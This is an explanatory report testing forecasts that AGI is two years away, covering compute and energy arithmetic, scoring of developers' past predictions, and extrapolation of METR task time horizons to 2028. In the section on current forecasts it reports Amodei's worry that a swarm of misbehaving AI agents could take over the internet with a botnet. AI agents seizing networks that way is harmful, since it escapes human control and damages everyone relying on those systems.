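# Is artificial general intelligence two years away? How to test the developers' forecasts and the argument that adding compute cannot get there

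## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build it. They work mostly with large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Making such a model takes researchers, data and a lot of computing power. Much of the argument over how soon AGI could arrive is about computing power, because companies can buy more of it and it is very expensive.

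The developers' claim, put simply, is that AGI is about two years away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in a 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI was two to three years away, which points to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that some leaders of top AI laboratories place AGI one to four years out.

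Critics claim that adding computing power will not produce AGI. The scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, disputes the premise that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that do the calculating). The AI researcher Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues from the physical reality of computation. A common version of the objection is that each step up in ability takes several times the computing power of the step before, so a company that relies on buying more chips will run out of money or electricity before it reaches AGI.

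Both claims can be true, because growth in computing power that could not continue until 2040 may still last until 2028, and that may be long enough. Both are false if more computing power does lead to AGI, but much later than the developers expect. Refuting one claim therefore does not establish the other, and each needs its own test.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change a forecast by years. Sarma and colleagues compare several of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of experts often ask about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing. Some forecasters set a higher bar, requiring AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kanchwala (2026) reported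 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. An AI that did most paid office work but learned nothing lasting from the job might come close to OpenAI's definition. Hassabis would probably not accept it as AGI, since he lists continuous learning among the problems researchers still have to solve. It is therefore fairest to judge each forecast by the forecaster's own definition.

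Forecast dates also depend on which event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when such a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the later moments when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. AI researchers usually forecast when the system will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy, so a researcher who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may not disagree.

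### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" is short for "computing power". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the word can mean either an amount of calculation or the hardware that does it. That hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images and can do many simple calculations at once. Google also has its own design, the tensor processing unit. In this debate, "adding GPUs" means adding AI chips of any make.

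The unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers give the speed of a chip in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A company with 100,000 GPUs, each keeping up 400 trillion FLOP per second, would take 29 days to complete that run.

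Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be 100 times larger than the run just described, or two orders of magnitude.

Developers make a model by training it. They feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever its output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The next stage, post-training, improves the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems.

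Inference means running the finished model. Every question a user types uses inference compute, and so does every step an AI agent takes on a task. Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a trillion replies use about as much compute as one frontier training run.

Testing either claim requires counting more than training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes large recent gains from letting models use more compute when answering a question, so that they can work through intermediate steps first. Companies also use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, according to Ostrovsky. Anyone evaluating a claim that compute has grown by some factor needs to know whether it refers to one run, one company's total, or all the AI chips in the world.

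### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of power. A machine that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy. A data centre that draws 1 GW day and night uses 8,760 GWh in a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Energy and power limit different things. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. A steady supply of 1 GW would deliver that much energy in 13 days. Over 100 days, it would take only about 0.13 GW. Both versions use the same energy and have roughly the same electricity bill, but the faster one needs a grid connection almost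 eight times as large. A power shortage limits how many chips can run at once, and a company can sometimes get round it by running fewer chips for longer.

People also often misunderstand each other because they confuse the two units. Ostrovsky estimates that an ordinary chatbot reply uses about 0.6 watt-hours of energy, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, and that all the world's AI computing together draws tens of gigawatts of power. These figures are consistent, but people who want to play down AI's electricity use tend to quote the small one, while people who are worried about it quote the large one.

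### Three readings of the objection

Critics sometimes say that "scaling linearly" cannot reach AGI. The phrase may mean at least three things, and evidence that would settle one would do little to settle the others. To distinguish them, suppose that a model's score on a test rises by one point with each tenfold increase in compute.

The phrase may mean that equal additions of compute bring smaller and smaller gains. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 raises the score by one point. Nine more units, from 10 to 19, raise it by only 0.28 of a point, and the next nine by 0.17. On this curve, a company that added the same number of chips every year would still make progress, but less each year.

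It may instead mean that compute must multiply to produce steady gains. The invented model gains its first point at 10 units, its second at 100 and its third at 1,000. This is the same curve that gives shrinking gains to a buyer who adds a fixed amount of compute each year, but a buyer who multiplies compute every year gets steady progress for as long as the multiplying continues. A critic who means this therefore still has to show when the multiplying must stop, and why.

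The remaining reading is that cost and energy rise in proportion to compute. This is true for identical chips, since twice as many cost twice as much and draw twice the power. But newer chips do more calculation per watt and per dollar (the figure per dollar is called price-performance), so spending and electricity use can grow more slowly than compute. Epoch AI, for example, found that the power demand of the largest training runs grew 2.2-fold a year while their compute grew four- to fivefold, because hardware became more efficient and runs became longer. Testing this reading requires comparing how fast compute grows, how fast hardware improves, and how fast the money and electricity available to AI companies increase.

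Marcus's wording also leaves room for an objection unrelated to growth rates, that present models may lack some ingredient that no amount of chips and data can supply. If so, even cheap, unlimited compute would not help, and calculations about GPUs and power stations would be irrelevant.

### Linear and exponential growth

Growth is linear when the total rises by the same amount each year, and exponential when the total is multiplied by the same factor each year. Suppose today's stock of compute is 1 and AGI needs 100 times as much. The 100 is only for illustration, because nobody knows the true number or whether there is one.

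If each year adds 1.5 times today's stock, the total after *t* years is 1 + 1.5*t*. It reaches 100 when *t* is 66, in late 2092.

If the stock instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the total after *t* years is 2.5 to the power *t*. It reaches 100 when *t* is log 100 divided by log 2.5, or about 5.0 years, which is late 2031. The calculation is quicker in orders of magnitude. A factor of 2.5 is about 0.4 of an order of magnitude, so growing by two orders of magnitude takes about five years.

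| Date | Adding 1.5 each year | Multiplying by 2.5 each year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| December 2028 | 4 | 6.25 |
| December 2031 | 8.5 | 98 |
| December 2036 | 16 | about 9,500 |

The linear and exponential paths do not differ in the first year. By December 2028, when the two-year forecast falls due, the exponential path is ahead by a factor of only about 1.6. The gap becomes enormous later, so the kind of growth matters far more to someone who expects AGI in the 2030s than to someone who expects it in 2028. But optimists cannot assume that the exponential path will continue indefinitely, because exponential growth in anything physical ends at some point. If the table's right-hand column continued for the 66 years that the linear path needs, it would reach roughly 10²⁶ times today's compute, which nobody is going to build.

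So far the industry has been multiplying its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the computing capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The example above applies the 2.5-fold rate to the total stock of compute, which is reasonable because if additions keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Under linear growth, the additions would stay flat, so an objection to adding a fixed number of GPUs each year doesn't apply to what the companies are doing. How long they can keep multiplying their compute is an open question.

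### The checks

Eight checks bear on the two claims, and for each of them the period to look at is December 2026 to December 2028.

1. Pin down each forecast: who made it, with which definition of AGI, for what date, and how the same person's earlier forecasts turned out. This gives a list of statements that events can prove right or wrong.
2. Extend measured trends in ability by two years. The main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The product is a range of task lengths for the end of 2028.
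3. Judge whether AI will speed up AI research, as AI systems take over more of the research and engineering from people. If it will, the trend lines need bending upwards, and this check shows by roughly how much.
4. Calculate what more compute buys. Researchers do this with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The answer is the gain to expect from ten or a hundred times the compute.
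5. Ask whether something besides compute is missing, such as the ability to go on learning after training. Here the result is a list of gaps, with the signs that would show them closing.
6. Estimate how fast effective compute can grow. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, because better methods reach the same ability with less calculation. This check delivers a growth factor for the two years.
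7. Work out the electricity, money and other resources that such growth takes, and compare them with what companies and power grids can supply. That shows which limit is likely to bind first, and about when.
8. Turn a slowdown in compute into a later date, in months or years, for someone who accepts the developers' forecast but doubts that compute can keep multiplying.

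## Pinning down each forecast and checking earlier ones

Checking a forecast takes six pieces of information: who made it, the exact words, what the speaker meant by AGI (or whatever term they used), the range of dates, how confident the speaker was, and where the words first appeared. Most public remarks about AGI lack at least one of these. The original source matters because press summaries often leave out the words that determine whether a forecast could be proved wrong.

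### From a remark to a forecast

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and prefers the term "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and works on its own at tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The model has no body, so the definition excludes physical work such as plumbing, but it is otherwise much more demanding than matching an ordinary professional.

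Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but said in the same sentence that it could be "considerably further out". One to two years from then is January 2027 to January 2028. Nothing could prove the sentence wrong, because "as little as" gives only the earliest date Amodei takes seriously and "considerably further out" sets no latest date, so he would still be right if powerful AI arrived in 2045.

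Amodei supplied the missing number soon afterwards, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him to name a year in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. As a test of whether such a system existed, he suggested that everyone in Washington would know about it.

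Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it fails. Amodei's reputation as a forecaster therefore depends almost entirely on his ten-year claim, rather than the two-year claim that gets the headlines.

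His stated confidence has also varied. In March 2025, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of Nobel-level AI in two, three or maybe four years, which means by March 2029 at the latest. About eleven months later, his 50/50 hunch extended to about the same date. Taken literally, these figures mean he had become less sure, but a few minutes after stating the hunch he told Patel that he had "very high conviction" about "a few years". People do not speak in calibrated probabilities, so a shift of 20 points between two conversations does not deserve much weight.

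Press versions are looser still. Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years, which still presents this as an earliest date. Semafor opened its report by saying that world-transforming AI "could be two years away", which makes the earliest date look like a best guess. Critics usually attack a version that also drops "could" and says such AI is two years away.

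Transcripts contain errors too. In McDowell's (2026) machine-made transcript of a talk Hassabis gave at Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis expects AGI in "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". He meant the year 2030, but a hurried reader could think he meant 20 or 30 years.

### The forecasts as they stand in December 2026

Amodei's later essays are mostly about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added in November that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain". Neither remark gives a date for powerful AI. But in the September essay he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet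 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

When Hassabis gave his October estimate of two to three years, he had stopped running DeepMind day to day and become its chair and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The change was announced in August.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an AI summit in India in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be a couple of years away. Elon Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave 2028 as his central date for AGI on his blog in 2011. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, he still gave AGI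 an even chance of arriving by 2028.

| Speaker and date | What has to exist | Window | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest | None | Amodei, essay |
| Amodei, early 2026 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2028 or 2029 | About 50%; 90% by early 2036 | Patel, interview |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | "My worry" | Amodei, essay |
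| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | None reported | Tom's Guide, from a magazine profile |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | About early 2028 | "May" | Summit speech |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | "Might" for 2026, firm for 2027 | Davos interview |
| Legg, 2023 | AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can | By 2028 | 50% | Podcast interview |

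Most of the dates fall between 2027 and 2029, but the experts are forecasting different things, so the similar dates don't show that they agree. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an exchange from Davos in which an interviewer recalled Altman's view that AGI is underdefined, and that people should agree it has "whooshed by" and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become "a marketing term". His own definition that week covered everything the human mind can do, including creating a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art. He then added physical skill at the level of elite athletes.

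So Altman uses "superintelligence" for a stage after AGI, but that stage might still fall short of what Hassabis calls AGI. Combining one man's definition with the other's date produces a forecast that neither man made. Kanchwala, in The Free Press Journal, made the same point about Amodei and Hassabis, and noted that agreement on a number does not prove it right.

### Forecasts that have come due

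In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person even after an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years", between August 2025 and August 2026. He warned that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He also made an exception in case companies or governments slowed things down for safety.

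Patel told Amodei in early 2026 that his forecast had been right, but said he was unsatisfied because he had imagined that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had explicitly declined to make that inference. The forecast came true as worded, but nobody had set a formal test in advance, and the judges were Amodei himself and Patel, who had asked him for the forecast.

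The forecast about computer code is more instructive because it includes numbers. At the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code, but if he meant the world's, he was badly wrong. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but no one seems to have argued that the industry-wide figure was close to 90%.

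The charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic, where the record runs as follows.

- In February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its production codebase, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported.
- In October 2025, a month after the outer deadline, Amodei said in an interview that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked if he meant all code, he replied that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by an AI safety group that had also talked to Anthropic employees, put the company-wide share of merged code at about half.
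- In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026).
- In June 2026 the company published its own account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its figure for May was more than 80%.

The official number, eight months after the deadline, was lower than the number an executive had given in January. Both could have been reported honestly, since people count different things. Redwood Research noted that including scripts run once and thrown away would have pushed the October share much closer to 90%. But Amodei did not mention throwaway scripts in his forecast, and a forecaster who chooses what to count afterwards can nearly always find a measure that fits the forecast.

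The forecast was wrong about merged code. Redwood Research read "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. The same analysis guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months. Anthropic was reporting "more than 80%" at month 14, so even that guess may have been slightly early. The forecast did get the direction right, though, and the rise was enormous. The technology blog Daring Fireball had marked the forecast's one-year anniversary in the calendar, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and that his remarks had been "too facile".

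The milestone Amodei had forecast, AI writing 90% of the code, also turned out to matter less than it sounded. Redwood Research guessed that reaching it would make engineers less than twice as productive. Amodei told Patel that it was "a very weak criterion" and listed stronger ones: AI writing all the code, then doing 90% of everything software engineers do, then all of it, then a 90% fall in demand for engineers. When he made the forecast in March 2025, his next sentence was that programmers would still have to decide what the program was for and how it should be designed.

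He also has an open forecast for a higher rung. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. That window closes in January 2027. A few weeks later he gave Patel "one or two years" for end-to-end coding. Nobody agreed in advance how to measure the share of an engineer's job that AI does, so people will probably disagree about whether this forecast came true.

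Musk's forecasts are easier to score. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. By March 2025 he had moved the date to 2026, as StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind* reported, and in January 2026 he moved it to the end of 2026 or else 2027. The 2025 forecast failed on any ordinary reading. Amodei, who has no reason to understate what AI can do, told Patel in early 2026 that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, plainly did not exist yet. The 2026 forecast has a few weeks left, but in October Hassabis still thought AGI was at least two years away.

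| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: like a well-educated person for an hour's talk | August 2025 to August 2026 | Came true as worded; no formal test |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Too hedged to score; over 80% at Anthropic two months later |
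| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | No agreed measure |
| Anthropic: AI matching or exceeding Nobel winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Musk, March 2024: smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, by March 2025: AGI | End of 2026 | Unmet in early December |

Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is the most important in the table because it is the closest thing to a test of the two-year claim that will come due soon. When Patel read it back to him, Amodei called the date a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. AI already meets some parts of the definition, such as proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which Amodei's essay lists among the things powerful AI could do. But the definition requires all of its parts at once, in most fields, and the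 company has only a few months left. In 2025 Redwood Research was more worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit the forecast was wrong than that the forecast would be wrong.

### Dates that move

A forecast that is always two years away, whatever the year, probably reflects the forecaster's mood. Musk's forecasts come close to this pattern. Between March 2024 and January 2026, his expected date moved from 2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027, a delay about as long as the time that had passed.

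Amodei's record is better than that. According to StartupCafe, he expected in January 2025 that AI would be better than humans at most tasks in two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. In January 2026 he wrote of one to two years, which gives the same dates. His dates did slip somewhat, since he had also spoken of "2026, maybe 2027", and the hunch he gave Patel extended to early 2029.

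Hassabis's forecast date moved later at first, as Musk's had, and then moved earlier. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. He gave the same answer in August 2025, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*, and again at Davos in January 2026, so the earliest date in his window moved from March 2030 to January 2031. In May 2026 he forecast 2030, give or take a year, and in October he forecast two to three years. That put his earliest date at October 2028, 27 months earlier than it had been in January.

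The October profile gave the estimate he was revising as three to five years, while other outlets gave five to ten. Both are correct, but for different months. In May 2026 he said 2030, give or take a year, which was roughly three to five years away.

Marcus compared the January and May forecasts and agreed with the January one. He shares the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave then and expects no AGI this decade. The comparison is fair, but the gap between the forecasts was smaller than it looks. At the same Davos meeting, Hassabis told another interviewer that he was still on "the same kind of timeline" as a year earlier, when he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Later in that session he said "five to 10 years", which would mean January 2031 at the earliest. These two statements, made within an hour of each other, are inconsistent. Readers should probably allow an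 error margin of about a year in a spoken forecast before drawing conclusions from a change in it.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he had changed his mind because AI agents had become useful that year and several developments had arrived sooner than he expected. A forecaster should revise a date on new evidence, but Hassabis has kept revising his in the same direction. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October. Someone who expects to move his estimate nearer again next month ought to move it now, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that he was reacting too slowly to begin with.

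Hassabis may also have changed his definition of AGI. In January he said it would need an athlete's control of a body, and that robotics was "way off". Kanchwala's account of the October profile describes AGI as human-level cognition and doesn't mention robots, though Hassabis may simply not have repeated the physical requirement to the magazine writer. If he has dropped it, some of the 27-month change in his forecast came from an easier definition. Published accounts also differ on his proposed test for scientific creativity, and anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 would want to know which is right. In Kanchwala's version, an AI trained on what people knew up to 1911 has to find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. In Exame's version, it has to get from the knowledge of 1901 to Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

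### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

The people making these forecasts see models and training results months before the public does. They also run companies that need enormous amounts of money, and investors will pay more for a company two years from AGI than for one twenty years away. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had filed draft paperwork for a stock-market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion.

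People inside the industry also question the motives behind these forecasts. Hassabis said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain", and that there might be ulterior motives behind some of the messaging, such as raising money. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged that he meant some of his own urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is a better reason than raising money, but it also encourages urgent claims.

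A motive to exaggerate does not show that someone has exaggerated, and developers sometimes say things that do not fit that motive. Amodei told the Davos audience that he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, and he has since called on the whole industry, himself included, to slow down. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read even this as marketing ahead of the share sale. That reading has a weakness, because it is hard to refute. If predicting fast progress and asking for slower progress both count as hype, nothing Amodei could say would count as sincere. Marcus has motives too, since he has a long public record of scepticism to defend and a newsletter to sell.

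Patel tried a more useful approach and asked about Anthropic's spending. If Amodei expected a country of geniuses within a couple of years, why was he not buying every data centre he could get? Amodei answered that he was less sure about revenue than about the technology. A company has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to buying $1 trillion of capacity per year, starting at the end of 2027, and revenue came in at $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. The answer is coherent, because Amodei may believe his forecast and still buy cautiously. But it means that the company's spending, which would be the most convincing evidence of what its leaders believe, is consistent with powerful AI arriving in 2028 or several years later.

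That leaves the track record as the best guide to how much inside knowledge helps a forecaster, and Amodei's forecast of how much of Anthropic's code Claude would write is a discouraging example. He was forecasting only six months ahead about his own company, and he could have asked someone to look up the figure. The date he gave was still too early, and he then claimed success before the company-wide figure supported it. Redwood Research concluded that people should put little trust in his off-the-cuff statements and much more in precise claims in Anthropic's official documents, where more people check the wording. That seems right, and it applies to other companies too, since nearly every AGI date in circulation comes from an interview or a speech.

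Amodei's 90% forecast gives a rough idea of what such a discount might do. He allowed at most six months, but after 14 months Anthropic was reporting a little over 80%, so he was off by a factor of at least 2.3. Stretching "two years" from January 2026 by the same factor gives autumn 2030. One forecast about one company's software is a very weak basis for a correction, and powerful AI could be late for reasons unrelated to Claude's progress in programming. But the adjusted date is close to Hassabis's estimate in May, and still much sooner than most people outside the industry expected when Amodei first spoke with Patel in 2023.

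## Extrapolating measured abilities two years ahead

Extending a measured trend gives a forecast that doesn't depend on trusting anyone who runs an AI company. The method is to measure some ability in a series of models, plot the results against the models' release dates, fit a line, and read off its value for December 2028. This assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, including the yearly multiplication of compute.

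Most tests cannot show a trend over many years, because no model can score above 100%. Each test is useful for the few years between being far too hard and far too easy, and its scores cannot be compared with those on the next test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem in March 2025. METR combined several sets of tasks, from very easy to very hard, and placed them all on one scale, the time each task takes a skilled person.

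### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check whether the result is right. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest take more than eight hours.

To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. These people are new to the project, so according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

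A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ T)))

*P* is the chance of success, *T* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply *P* falls each time *T* doubles. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because when *T* equals *H* the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is 1.39/β doublings below *H*.

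According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 estimated that the best public models of that winter succeeded at 50% of tasks about 12 hours long and 80% of tasks 1.5 hours long. Those lengths are three doublings apart, so β is about 0.46. A model on that curve would succeed at 61% of six-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. At a 50% success rate, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

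### The estimates and where they run out

The first four rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its horizons in January with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The fifth is the estimate that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discussed in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), where she warned against taking it literally. The last is the figure that Marcus gave in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* for the chart METR published in May.

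| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | At the limit of the test |

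The error ranges widen because the test became too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't in order to bracket its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few to establish the upper limit of its ability. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

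In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker on work that needs judgment.

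### Choosing a doubling time

METR's data support several doubling times, depending on the starting year of the trend line. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, with an error range of 107 to 161, and since 2024 every 89 days. The most recent growth in the table above is similar. The horizon rose from two hours for o3 to twelve for Opus 4.6 in ten months, which is 2.6 doublings, or one about every four months.

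The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides a rougher check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI has measured about 14 points of progress a year since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The two measures are not really independent, because the rule was fitted to models that METR had already tested.

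Two statistical re-analyses help show how far to trust these numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This probably made some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 easier to achieve. But the best models have had time horizons above 30 minutes since about the end of 2024, and growth has not slowed.

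The other re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this possible bias remains untested.

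### The extrapolation to December 2028

The formula for extending the line is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where *H₀* is today's horizon, *t* is the number of months ahead and *d* is the doubling time in months. Over 24 months, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and one of four months multiplies it by 64. The 89-day figure would multiply it by roughly 300, but two years is a long way to extend a line fitted to two years of data.

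Today's horizon is uncertain. The last usable measurement, from May, was 16 hours. Seven more months of growth at the slower rate would make it 32 hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours by converting Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths. The table uses both starting points, with a working week of 40 hours and a working year of 2,000.

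| Horizon in December 2026 | December 2028, doubling every seven months | December 2028, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 172 hours (about 4 weeks) | 1,024 hours (about half a year) |
| 35 hours | 377 hours (about 9 weeks) | 2,240 hours (just over a year) |

If the trend holds, models at the end of 2028 will succeed half the time at tidy software tasks that take a person between a month and a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers who plan on longer timelines should reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Even the slowest trend line here reaches tasks of that length within the two years.

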